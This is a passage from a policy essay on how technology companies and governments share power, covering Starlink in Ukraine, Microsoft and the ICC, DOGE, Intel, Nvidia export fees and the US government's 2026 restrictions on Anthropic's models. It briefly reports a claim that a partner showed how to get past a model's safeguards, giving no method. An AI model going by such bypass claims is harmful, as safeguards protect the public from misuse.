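Eight months later, Ukraine was affected again. On 13 October 2026, Serhiy Beskrestnov, a presidential adviser, reported that SpaceX had restricted some Starlink services. Musk first replied that "POTUS makes the call", according to The News International's *Elon Musk addresses SpaceX’s move to restrict Starlink in Ukraine* (2026). He was referring to Starshield, the military version of Starlink. In *Musk points to Trump behind any slowdown in Ukraine's Starshield system* (2026), Euronews interpreted his reply to mean that Trump was behind any slowdown.

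The Telegraph soon reported that Musk had urged Trump to impose the restrictions. According to Murdoch (2026), in *Musk pushed Trump to slow Starlink in Ukraine*, the restrictions forced Ukraine to call off some drone missions and made it harder to shoot down the jet-powered drones Russia was sending against its cities. On 20 October, people familiar with the matter said that Musk himself had decided to impose the restrictions (CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*).

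Starlink returned to full speed on the morning of 24 October, and that day Musk acknowledged that SpaceX had slowed it. BNN Bloomberg's *Elon Musk says he cut back Starlink access in Ukraine* (2026) quotes his explanation that using a civilian service for offensive drone strikes "has never been allowed, nor should it be". He said the company had closed a loophole, but still maintained that the US government controlled Starshield. Ukrainian officials denied that the army had broken Starlink's terms (Scripps News' *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms* (2026)).

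Some of these accounts could be true together. Zelensky said that both Starlink and Starshield had been slow, so Musk may have restricted one and Trump the other, perhaps at Musk's request. But *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning* (Zoria, 2026) notes that Musk had blamed Washington for ten days before he said, "We simply enforced our terms."

During those ten days, the Ukrainians didn't know whether they needed diplomats to change a decision by Trump or had to persuade a businessman, Musk, about the meaning of his terms of service. The case fails the accountability test even if the decision was defensible.

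The terms also restricted how Ukraine could fight, as a law of war does. International law lets an army attack military targets whether the attack is offensive or defensive, but Musk's rule forbids offensive strikes. It isn't obvious how SpaceX could enforce this by slowing connections, since a drone that intercepts Russian drones over Kyiv also needs a fast link. Zelensky said that restoring the speeds had improved Ukraine's air defence. A parliament could have considered this, and heard Ukraine's case, before passing a similar rule.

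Ukraine got its service back, but it can't easily prevent another interruption because no other satellite network offers as many terminals and as much capacity. Poland's foreign minister said in 2025 that his country was spending about $50 million a year on Starlink for Ukraine, but Poland doesn't control where the service works or how fast it is.

### The prosecutor's email

In the case of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, the US government made the decision. In November 2024, the court issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The following February, Trump ordered sanctions against the court and its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. American companies may not provide services to a sanctioned person without a government licence, and anyone who deliberately does so can go to prison.

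In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Many people in Europe concluded that Microsoft had cut off the court. Microsoft denied this and said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. It confirmed that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official.

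These statements are consistent, since the court kept its Microsoft services while one man lost his. It is unclear from Microsoft's wording whether its own staff or the court's disconnected him, but either way the reason was the sanctions. Other companies acted similarly. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court whom the United States added to the sanctions list that August, said he had lost his accounts with several American companies and that a travel site had cancelled a hotel booking he had made in France.

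Microsoft couldn't lawfully have ignored the order, but it could have asked a judge to block it, with some chance of success. In July 2025, a federal judge in Maine stopped the government from enforcing the order against two American human rights advocates who had worked with the International Criminal Court. Weeks before the news about Khan's account, Microsoft had promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, but that promise didn't clearly cover an order affecting one official.

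The court had 125 member countries at the time, not including the United States. None of the members had voted for Trump's order, and they had no procedure for appealing it. In October 2025, the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a company owned by the German government. The switch will protect the court's documents better, but it can't make an American bank or travel site serve a judge who is under sanctions.

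### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A few months after Khan lost his account, Microsoft cut off some services to Israel's military without an order from any government. In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the military's electronic intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, largely in the Netherlands. Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

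Smith based the decision on Microsoft's terms of service, which forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. He also said the company hadn't looked at the customer's data. It relied on its own business records, such as how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands. Microsoft could therefore enforce its rule only after journalists had told it what to look for. An earlier review, published that May, had found no evidence that the Israeli military had broken the company's terms.

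Microsoft made this decision in a similar way to Musk, by interpreting its own contract, though many people will like its decision better than his. Neither Palestinians nor the Israeli public had a right to a hearing, where the Israeli public might have argued that the recordings prevented attacks. Employees who had protested against the contracts probably had more influence than either group.

The decision also had limited effects. According to the Guardian, the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft continued to serve the rest of the Israeli military. It refused to take part in the surveillance, but Israel, unlike Ukraine in October 2026, had other suppliers and could still decide whether to continue.

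Public authorities could also have acted, because European data protection law applies to data centres in Europe. By the time the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked Ireland's data protection regulator to investigate Microsoft's role, in December 2025, the data had already gone. The regulator can still demand records and impose a fine, and a court can review its decision.

### Who gets a dangerous model first

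In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to sell a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. It said the model was so much better at hacking than earlier ones that criminals could do great damage with it. Instead, Anthropic gave it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. That June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was unsure how much the model helped in finding them.

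Any private company may choose its customers, but when Anthropic chooses which software makers join the programme, it also in effect decides which members of the public are protected first. Suppose two hospitals use software from different makers, and both programs have equally dangerous flaws. If only one maker is in the programme, its customers will probably be safe months before the other's. The second hospital's patients are no worse off than before, and they too benefit from Anthropic keeping the model away from criminals, but they remain exposed for longer.

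How much this matters depends on how long the selected organisations keep their advantage. If other developers kept to the trend, they would have needed about seven months to catch up. Anthropic shortened the wait for some purposes on 9 June, when it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The safeguards on that model sent some requests to a weaker one, so people outside the programme may still not have had the full ability.

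Anthropic said it had discussed the model with US officials, but no American law required it to get anyone's permission before it drew up the list. California's SB 53 gives the state no say over who may use a model. The EU's AI Office couldn't enforce the AI Act's rules for such models until August. The US government could still intervene, as it did in June when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for a few weeks.

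Private decisions of this kind have a long history in computer security. When researchers at Google's Project Zero find a flaw in another company's software, they tell the company and normally give it 90 days to fix the problem before they publish the details. Hardly anyone regards this as a claim to sovereignty. But those researchers usually deal with one flaw and one company that can fix it, whereas Anthropic had to choose among thousands of organisations that could have used its model.

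A government might not have chosen better than Anthropic. The US National Security Agency kept a flaw in Windows secret for years to use it for spying. Its tool for exploiting the flaw leaked, and in 2017 the tool helped the WannaCry attack spread around the world and disrupt hospitals across England. A public body with early access to Mythos would also have been tempted to keep flaws secret for spying. But voters can hold a government responsible for such a choice once they learn of it, while Anthropic answers mainly to its investors and customers.

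### Rules that a company writes for itself

Anthropic also publishes a "constitution" for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave and why. Other developers have similar documents. These documents affect millions of people because they determine what a model will explain, refuse or warn about. It is better for a company to publish its rules than to keep them secret.

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that such rules can improve how a company uses its power without giving it the right to that power. He compares them with Meta's Oversight Board, which, much like a court, hears appeals against the removal of posts and gives reasons for its rulings. Abiri writes that "procedural polish cannot substitute for public authorship." The board can make removals less arbitrary, but it can't explain why Meta should be in charge of so much public speech.

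Abiri separates this problem from alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the right goals safely. Even a perfectly well-behaved model could lack legitimacy if the people living with its rules don't accept that the company had the right to set them. Most of the article's remedies involve public institutions. For example, lawmakers could set binding limits on the companies' rulebooks and give the people affected a way to challenge a rule and get an impartial review.

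A company could try to get closer to public authorship by asking the public what its rules should be. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and trained an experimental model on the result. This was a serious attempt, but Anthropic decided whom to ask, how to turn the answers into rules and whether to use them in its products, and the participants had no right to insist on any outcome.

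Abiri's account has a difficulty because it defines legitimacy as people's belief that power is rightful. If most people trusted Anthropic more than their parliament, the company would seem more legitimate by that definition. It may be safer to base the argument on control, as Schaake did when she told Zingales that people know how to get a bad rule changed when a public body made it.

It is also hard to say which public should authorise these decisions. A US law on Claude's behaviour would have the consent of Americans, but people in many other countries use Claude too. Ukrainians elected neither Trump nor Musk. Moving a decision from a company to a government gives it democratic authority only for that government's citizens.

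### Whose decisions they were

The reported shutdown near Beryslav in 2022 comes closest to a company replacing a public decision with its own. Ukraine's government and army are responsible for deciding where to fight, and nobody had given Musk a part in that. Switching off a hundred terminals during an offensive is effectively a military decision. SpaceX was donating some of the service, and a donor may stop giving, but it can give notice first.

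If Musk's final account is right, the slowdown of October 2026 belongs in the same category, at least for ordinary Starlink. The US government may have made the decision about Starshield. Crimea is a weaker example than its fame suggests, because Musk only refused to extend the service and US sanctions may have required him to refuse.

SpaceX carried out Ukraine's wishes when it blocked the Russian terminals, and Khan lost his email because of a US government order. The white list helped Ukraine defend its own territory, while the sanctions let the United States disrupt an international court it had never joined. Khan's case should worry Europeans about Washington more than about Microsoft, although Washington could disrupt the court so easily only because the court depended on American companies.

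Microsoft, in its decision about Unit 8200, and Anthropic, in its decision about Mythos, used a company's ordinary freedom to choose its customers where lawmakers had left a gap. Nobody ordered these decisions, and they didn't displace a public decision because no public body had the job of making one. Congress could close that gap for models like Mythos by passing a law, but Ukraine's parliament can't do the same for Starlink because its laws don't bind an engineer in California.

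## Deals between governments and technology companies

Musk could restrict Starlink without asking a government, but technology companies also gain a great deal from deals with people in office. It is often hard to tell which side is using the other in these deals, which give donors public jobs, governments a share of companies or their sales, and data-centre builders tax breaks.

### A merger or a patron?

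In 2021, Ian Bremmer described technology companies as competing with states. He revised that argument in May 2025 in "The Technopolar Paradox", which he summarised for GZERO Media, writing that some technology leaders who once hoped to escape the state were now trying to capture it. He warns of a "fusion of state and tech power", in which public institutions serve the aims of a small technology elite.

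Bremmer gives a practical reason for this change and an ideological one. The practical reason is that AI, quantum computing and biotechnology can't grow large without state support, so companies need to be on good terms with Washington. The ideological reason is that some of their leaders have turned against democracy. He cites Peter Thiel's view that freedom and democracy aren't compatible, and Musk's call for a "modern-day Sulla", after the Roman dictator, though Bremmer acknowledges that this call may have started as a joke.

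A sceptic could argue that the same deals show a president rewarding companies that please him and charging those that need something from him. On this reading, the companies depend on his favour and would probably prefer clear rules that cost them nothing.

The president and the companies would exchange favours whether they were partners in government or he was their patron, so a list of favours can't show which reading is right. Refusals and quarrels are more informative. If the companies are partners, they should be able to refuse the president's terms, and he should suffer if he turns on one of them. If he is their patron, he can change his terms whenever he likes, and they will lose what they have gained once he loses interest.

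### Musk in government

Musk spent nearly $300 million to help Trump win in 2024. Trump then brought him into the White House as an unpaid adviser and the public leader of DOGE. American presidents have long made big donors ambassadors, but Musk's role gave him a say over the agencies that regulate his companies.

DOGE had little formal authority. Trump's order of 20 January 2025 turned the US Digital Service, the government's in-house technology team, into the US DOGE Service. According to an audit for Congress, GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), the order required agency heads to set up DOGE teams to advise them. It also required agency heads to give the DOGE Service full and prompt access to all their unclassified records and computer systems. The agencies kept the power to dismiss staff or cancel a programme.

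Musk's position was even less clear. In February 2025 a White House official told a court that Musk had no formal authority to make government decisions and didn't work for the DOGE Service. Two weeks earlier, Musk had boasted of feeding USAID, the foreign aid agency, "into the wood chipper". In March a judge in Maryland found that Musk had probably acted as a senior official without the Senate's approval when USAID's headquarters closed. An appeals court suspended that ruling ten days later, partly because regular officials had approved the decisions. It's quite possible that Musk made the decisions and the officials only signed them, but this is difficult to prove in court.

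The evidence about the data DOGE reached is much better. Most tax refunds, benefits and federal salaries go through the payment systems of one Treasury bureau. GAO found that a DOGE employee could view, copy and print data in three of these systems in January and February 2025. The bureau also accidentally let the employee create, change and delete data in one of them for a time. GAO found no sign of changes, but the employee sent payment information to a DOGE team at another agency without encrypting it or getting approval. The bureau had given the employee a laptop without making sure that they agreed to the bureau's security rules.

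Treasury also gave the duties of its fiscal assistant secretary, who oversees the bureau, to another member of the DOGE team, Tom Krause, while he was still chief executive of the software company Cloud Software Group. A serving company head holding a senior public post is closer to the merger Bremmer describes than anything in the audit's findings about passwords and laptops.

After 19 states sued, a judge blocked the team's access to Treasury data that February, warning of "irreparable harm", according to ABC News' *Federal judge blocks Elon Musk's DOGE team from accessing sensitive taxpayer data* (2025). A final decision on the government's personnel records took far longer. The Office of Personnel Management holds sensitive information about tens of millions of federal employees, retirees and job applicants. On 20 October 2026, Judge Denise Cote ruled that it had broken the Privacy Act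 by opening these records to DOGE. *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (Trujillo, 2026) quotes her finding that nothing in the record showed "a modernization agenda" had prompted the access, which contradicts DOGE's official purpose. Trujillo works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which is on the winning side, but the finding is the judge's own.

The ruling came 21 months after DOGE's access began, when many of its staff had already left. The plaintiffs still want the court to order any remaining copies deleted, according to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026). The government argues that the court needn't order anything more, according to The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026). In a separate case, the Supreme Court let DOGE use Social Security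 records in June 2025 while the lawsuit continued. The judge in that case has since opened an inquiry into whether DOGE defied her earlier orders to stop, according to Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*.

Bremmer speculated that government data might be going into AI models at Musk's company xAI. If true, that would be strong evidence of a merger, but he offered nothing to support the speculation, and the message that GAO traced went to another government office.

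Musk left the government at the end of May 2025 and fell out with Trump within days over a tax and spending bill that Musk called an abomination. Trump withdrew the nomination of Musk's ally Jared Isaacman to run NASA and threatened to cancel government contracts with Musk's companies. Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts, but withdrew the threat the same day. The bill passed, and Musk announced a new political party that summer but did little to build it. By the autumn he and Trump were on friendly terms again, and Trump nominated Isaacman a second time.

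The quarrel supports both readings in part. Musk's $300 million bought him a place in government that Trump could take away in a week, and he couldn't stop a bill he opposed. That looks like patronage, but the Wall Street Journal reported that officials who reviewed SpaceX's contracts found that the Pentagon and NASA couldn't do without most of them. SpaceX's position, unlike Musk's office, therefore didn't depend on Trump's goodwill.

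DOGE does poorly on the accountability test. People could contest its actions, and unions and states often did so successfully. But they could rarely find out in time who had made a decision, and a judge can't easily undo the copying of a database.

### A tenth of Intel

The US government became one of Intel's largest shareholders in August 2025. Intel had won up to $11 billion in grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to bring chip manufacturing back to America, but had received only about $2.2 billion when the Trump administration froze the rest.

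On 22 August, Intel announced that the government would buy 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9% stake. The government funded the $8.9 billion purchase with $5.7 billion of unpaid CHIPS grants and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the military. In return, it dropped conditions on earlier grants that could have required Intel to share profits or repay the money.

Intel called this an investment, while Trump said that the United States had paid nothing for shares worth about $11 billion. If Intel was certain to get the grant money anyway, the government received the stock for free. If the government could have kept the money, it bought the shares at a discount of about $2 billion. Either way, the other shareholders bore the cost, because the new shares reduced their percentage of the company.

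Court documents that became public in November 2026 show how the government got these terms. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) relays Wired's reporting on internal notes of a call between Intel's finance chief and David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer. Shapiro warned Intel against "thinking that this is a negotiation". He accepted that the board could refuse, but said refusing would have consequences he couldn't predict. He also told Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. Earlier in the month of the call, Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to China. The board found the economic terms unattractive but approved the deal two days after the call.

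Intel's lawyers insist that the board did negotiate and got better terms, such as the immediate release of the grants. They have to argue this because a shareholder, Richard Paisner, is suing the directors for giving in to "extortion". But the notes suggest that refusing would have had consequences for Intel that nobody would specify, as the patronage reading predicts.

Some details suggest a closer partnership. Before meeting Trump, Tan asked for help from Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who both had good connections to the president. Intel later hired one of Trump's economic advisers to run its government relations, according to Modern Diplomacy's *How Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Won Trump’s Backing* (2025). A month after the deal, Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel, though Huang said the administration had played no part in the investment.

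The government has no seat on Intel's board and no special right to information, and it must vote with the board on most questions. Its tenth of the votes therefore normally supports the current managers, which makes it slightly harder for other shareholders to remove them. The one clear restriction on Intel is a warrant that lets the government buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share if Intel ever owns less than 51% of its manufacturing business. That would make it expensive for Intel to sell its factories.

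The stake has been a profitable but volatile investment so far. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) calculates that it was worth about $61 billion at its peak in June 2026 and about $24 billion in early November. The profit has no bearing on whether the government was entitled to demand the shares. *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the Justice Department says the CHIPS Act expressly permits the arrangement. The Delaware court was due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

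The terms were public from the first day, unlike those of many government contracts. But Shapiro's warning became public only when an investor sued, and ordinary taxpayers, who put up the $8.9 billion, might not have had standing to sue.

### A share of chip sales to China

Nvidia and AMD need US government licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. In August 2025 they agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling two weaker models there, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308. That December, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue.

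Huang told a House inquiry in December 2026 how he and Trump arrived at the second figure. Trump opened at 50%, Huang suggested 15%, and Trump decided on 25%. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) quotes the transcript. Huang called the chance to sell in China "a big gift" and estimated that the market Nvidia had left behind was worth roughly $100 billion a year.

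The president settled the rate of Nvidia's export fee in conversation with the company, which is unusual for a tax. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified that the company considered such fees unlawful under export law as well. Bardella (2026) reports in *THE AGENDA* that Teter also said Nvidia had paid nothing, though it had disclosed to investors that the government expected 15%. In 2025, Nvidia had told investors that the government had published no rule requiring the payment, so the government may never have billed it. For the H200, the government used a different legal form, a 25% tariff imposed in January 2026 on chips that enter the United States for testing before they go on to China. The charge is therefore technically on imports.

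Very little money has come from this either. The Commerce Department has licensed nearly 580,000 H200 chips for Chinese buyers. If Nvidia sold them all for, say, $30,000 each, the government would get

580,000 × $30,000 × 0.25 ≈ $4.4 billion

But Beijing first blocked the imports, then allowed only small quantities. BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026) reports that these sales made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter it reported in August. Nvidia also wrote off $400 million of unsold H200s.

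The talks over the rate are consistent with a president charging for favours. Nvidia, the world's most valuable company, thinks export fees are illegal but didn't sue, because the same government decides on its licences. Huang said only that Nvidia would comply with a properly enacted rule that covered the whole industry. Trump has since talked about taking a stake in Nvidia too.

Nvidia did get something important, though, which was approval to sell chips that the government had restricted because they could help China's military. The House Foreign Affairs Committee says the approved buyers include Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, objected to the first deal, saying that export controls "aren't bargaining chips". If the money or Huang changed officials' minds, a company helped to buy a change in security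 policy, but if officials had already concluded that the sales were safe, the fee was a tax on a harmless trade. To tell which happened, one would need to see what officials advised before the talks about percentages began.

Nobody has published that advice, which is one reason the arrangement fails the accountability test. The public learned of the 50% demand a year after the H200 decision, when Congress released the transcript of a closed hearing. Before the hearing, Trump's lawyers had sent Huang's team guidance asking for "thoughtful" answers. Congress got Huang and Teter to testify, but it never voted on the rates.

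### National partnerships with OpenAI

Governments outside the United States have been signing agreements with AI companies that commit them to much less, despite grander language. On 21 July 2025, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a memorandum of understanding. They agreed to look for uses of AI in public services and the wider economy, to explore investment in data centres, and to share technical information with the government's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities.

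The British government has published its memorandum with OpenAI. The memorandum isn't legally binding, so the government can't sue if OpenAI decides not to build anything in Britain. It involves no payment, and any purchase needs a separate contract. Britain had already signed a similar memorandum with Anthropic, so it hasn't tied itself to one supplier.

OpenAI mostly gets access and a form of endorsement. A company that helps ministers work out what AI is good for will be well placed to sell it to them. The Guardian reported in August 2025 that Kyle and Altman had also discussed giving everyone in Britain the paid version of ChatGPT, which might have cost £2 billion. Nothing came of it. The public could read the memorandum, which committed nobody to anything, but Kyle and Altman discussed the much more expensive idea in private.

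Through OpenAI for Countries, a programme launched in May 2025, OpenAI offers to help countries build data centres on their own territory and adapt ChatGPT to local languages and public services. In return, it expects partner countries to invest in Stargate, its data-centre project, including its sites in the United States. The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI and several other companies are building a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts planned for 2026.

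OpenAI said it was running the programme in coordination with the US government, which has to approve exports of the chips. Their interests coincide, since OpenAI gets customers and capital and Washington gets allies that rely on American technology. This is some of the better evidence for Bremmer's merger, and it involves no threats or fees. The Emirates have no elected government that a company could displace, but a democracy that joined would depend on both OpenAI and Washington.

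These partnerships are difficult to judge by the accountability test. The British memorandum is public, but it is too vague for a parliament to tell whether either side has kept to it. For the programme as a whole, OpenAI has published announcements and partners' names rather than full agreements. A reasonable rule would require any agreement involving public land, electricity, data or money to be published before it takes effect.

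### Data centres under other names

Local deals over data centres are much smaller, but secrecy does the most obvious damage there. Schaake told Stanford HAI that big technology companies often bid for these projects under another name, and that their consultants describe the benefits while hiding how much energy the sites will need. Her Texas example was Midlothian, near Dallas, where Google called itself Sharka LLC. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that the tax break was worth more than $10 million over ten years. According to GCN Press's summary of Schaake's book, Microsoft has used the same method elsewhere.

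Officials often sign confidentiality agreements too. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, looked at 31 places in Virginia with existing or planned data centres and found that officials in 25 of them had signed one. A council member may then know which company is involved but be unable to tell the people who will live next to the site.

Companies have a decent reason for some of this secrecy. If landowners know that Google wants their field, they will ask for a higher price, and a rival may learn where Google is expanding. But that reason no longer applies once the company has secured an option to buy the land at a fixed price. It doesn't justify keeping the company's name secret until after a council has voted on a tax break.

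Schaake also described Dutch towns where part-time councillors had to decide on enormous data centres while facing companies with large teams of lawyers and consultants. The best-known case is Zeewolde, a town of about 22,000 people, where the company behind the applicant, Polder Networks, turned out to be Meta. In December 2021 the council voted 11 to 8 to approve what would have been the country's largest data centre. Three months later, a local party that opposed it won the municipal election. Parliament was also pressing the national government, which owned some of the land, not to sell, and Meta gave up the plan in July 2022.

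The people of Zeewolde could reverse the decision because they learned that the company was Meta before construction began, while residents of Midlothian learned of Google's involvement too late. Both are examples of structural power, as was the cities' competition for Amazon's second headquarters. The two cases have little to do with a merger of state and technology power or with presidential favours.

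That power seems to have weakened in 2026. Microsoft said in January that it would no longer ask towns to lower its property taxes, and in November voters decided against data centres in nearly all the ballot measures about them. A company facing a hostile public has more reason to hide its name, though being found out would also do it more harm.

Schaake proposes standard rules for disclosing who is behind a project and how much energy it will use. She said in 2024 that companies had no obligation to report their energy and water use. That was too sweeping for the EU, where operators of all but the smallest data centres have had to report both since that year. But the European Commission publishes only totals, which don't help a councillor decide how to vote on a single data centre.

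Her rules would work best if the company had to disclose its name, its expected power and water use, and the value of any tax break some weeks before the vote. The councillors would still need somebody to check the company's figures. Small towns can rarely afford their own engineer, so a regional or national office would have to lend them one.

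## When governments overrule the companies

A town that rejects a data centre only forces the company to build elsewhere, but a national government can make a company withdraw a product everywhere, as the US government did to Anthropic in June 2026. Courts and regulators in Brazil, Europe and the American states have also fined technology companies, sued them or blocked their services. These cases are the best evidence against the tech coup thesis, though their strength depends on who gave the order and under what law.

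### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The first confrontation in 2026 was over a contract. The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to allow the use of their models "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic asked for exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon refused. In February, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). In early March, the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which required the military to stop using Claude and barred defence contractors from using it in their government work.

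Congress wrote the laws behind this designation to keep out suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage or spy on government systems. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws that send disputes to different courts. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order and one of the designations. She found that the government was probably punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. On 8 April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case.

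The two rulings let civilian agencies use Claude again while the military kept excluding it. The administration was still defending the label in court in August, and by autumn GSA was offering agencies a new discount on Claude.

Anthropic's terms didn't displace a public decision. One could argue that the company overreached, since elected governments decide how to fight wars and a supplier that forbids certain uses narrows their choices. But a contract term binds only a customer who signs it, and the Pentagon could buy elsewhere. OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified systems almost immediately. The label did more than end a purchase, since it also affected contractors who were happy with Claude. Judge Lin remarked that the Pentagon could simply have stopped using it.

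Trump was able to punish Anthropic until a judge stopped part of the punishment, which counts against the idea of a coup by companies.

### An order that disclaims licensing

Mythos, the model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to sell in April, changed the administration's approach to new models. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Agencies had 60 days to work out the details.

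On paper, all of this was voluntary, and a company could ignore it. Under one clause, the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security pointed out that the administration would have needed an existing law, or a new one from Congress, to create such a requirement lawfully.

### Eighteen days without Fable

On Friday 12 June at 5:21 p.m., three days after the general release of Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. From then on, the company needed a licence to let any foreign national use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic disabled both models for everybody within hours because it can't reliably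 sort its users by nationality.

The department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies send abroad. American law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The department's export bureau can notify a single company by letter that it now needs a licence. These "is informed" letters take effect immediately, with no published draft or public comments. The bureau had used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

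The law probably does not reach this far. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from every country. A deemed export also requires a "release" of technology or source code. Fable's users type questions and get answers, but they never see the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not cover it.

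The government could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers to an enormous number of questions. But people can also work backwards, with difficulty, from a finished program to its source code, and the rules still don't treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export. Rozenshtein suggests a better argument, that some answers, such as help with a cyberattack, may themselves be controlled technology. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it is harder to see how it would justify barring every foreigner from asking Fable anything.

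A company called Legion Legaltech raised some of these objections in court on 23 June. Anthropic negotiated instead. It had several reasons to avoid court, so the government didn't need a strong legal case to get its way. A lawsuit might not have been any faster, since Judge Lin had taken 17 days to rule on the Pentagon's label and the Commerce Department lifted its controls after 18. The export control law also exempts most decisions from the usual rules on judicial review, so Anthropic would have had to show that the letter violated the constitution or clearly went beyond what the law allows. Anthropic had also recently filed to sell shares to the public, and a long fight with the government could have frightened investors.

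The two sides also disagree about the facts. David Sacks, who had by then left his White House job, said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the trick was narrow and could get similar help from other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The public can't tell who is right, because it hasn't seen the test. Some people had little sympathy for Anthropic, including Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted by Kahn, who thought the company had made the government's case itself by describing its products as so dangerous.

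The trusted partner was reportedly Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and rents it computing power. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export bureau, was asked about this at a House hearing in July. He wouldn't confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". According to Kessler, it rested on the government's own evaluation, which is done by another part of the Commerce Department. If Amazon did prompt the letter, it helped decide where the government used its power, and the government depended on it to notice the danger. But the government could act on the warning without any company's help.

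The department eased the controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on protocols for these and future models. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

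Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a post quoted by Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is hard to reconcile with an order that states that it creates no preclearance, and it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to get approval.

### GPT-5.6 and the threat behind a request

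OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it gave the model to only about 20 government-approved companies (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). OpenAI called this a short-term step and said it didn't want such a process to become the "long-term default" (Fortune, 2026). It released the model broadly on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026), a day after news that the administration had given permission.

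The government did not need to send OpenAI a letter, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler told the House hearing that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process. A super PAC's threat can work the same way.

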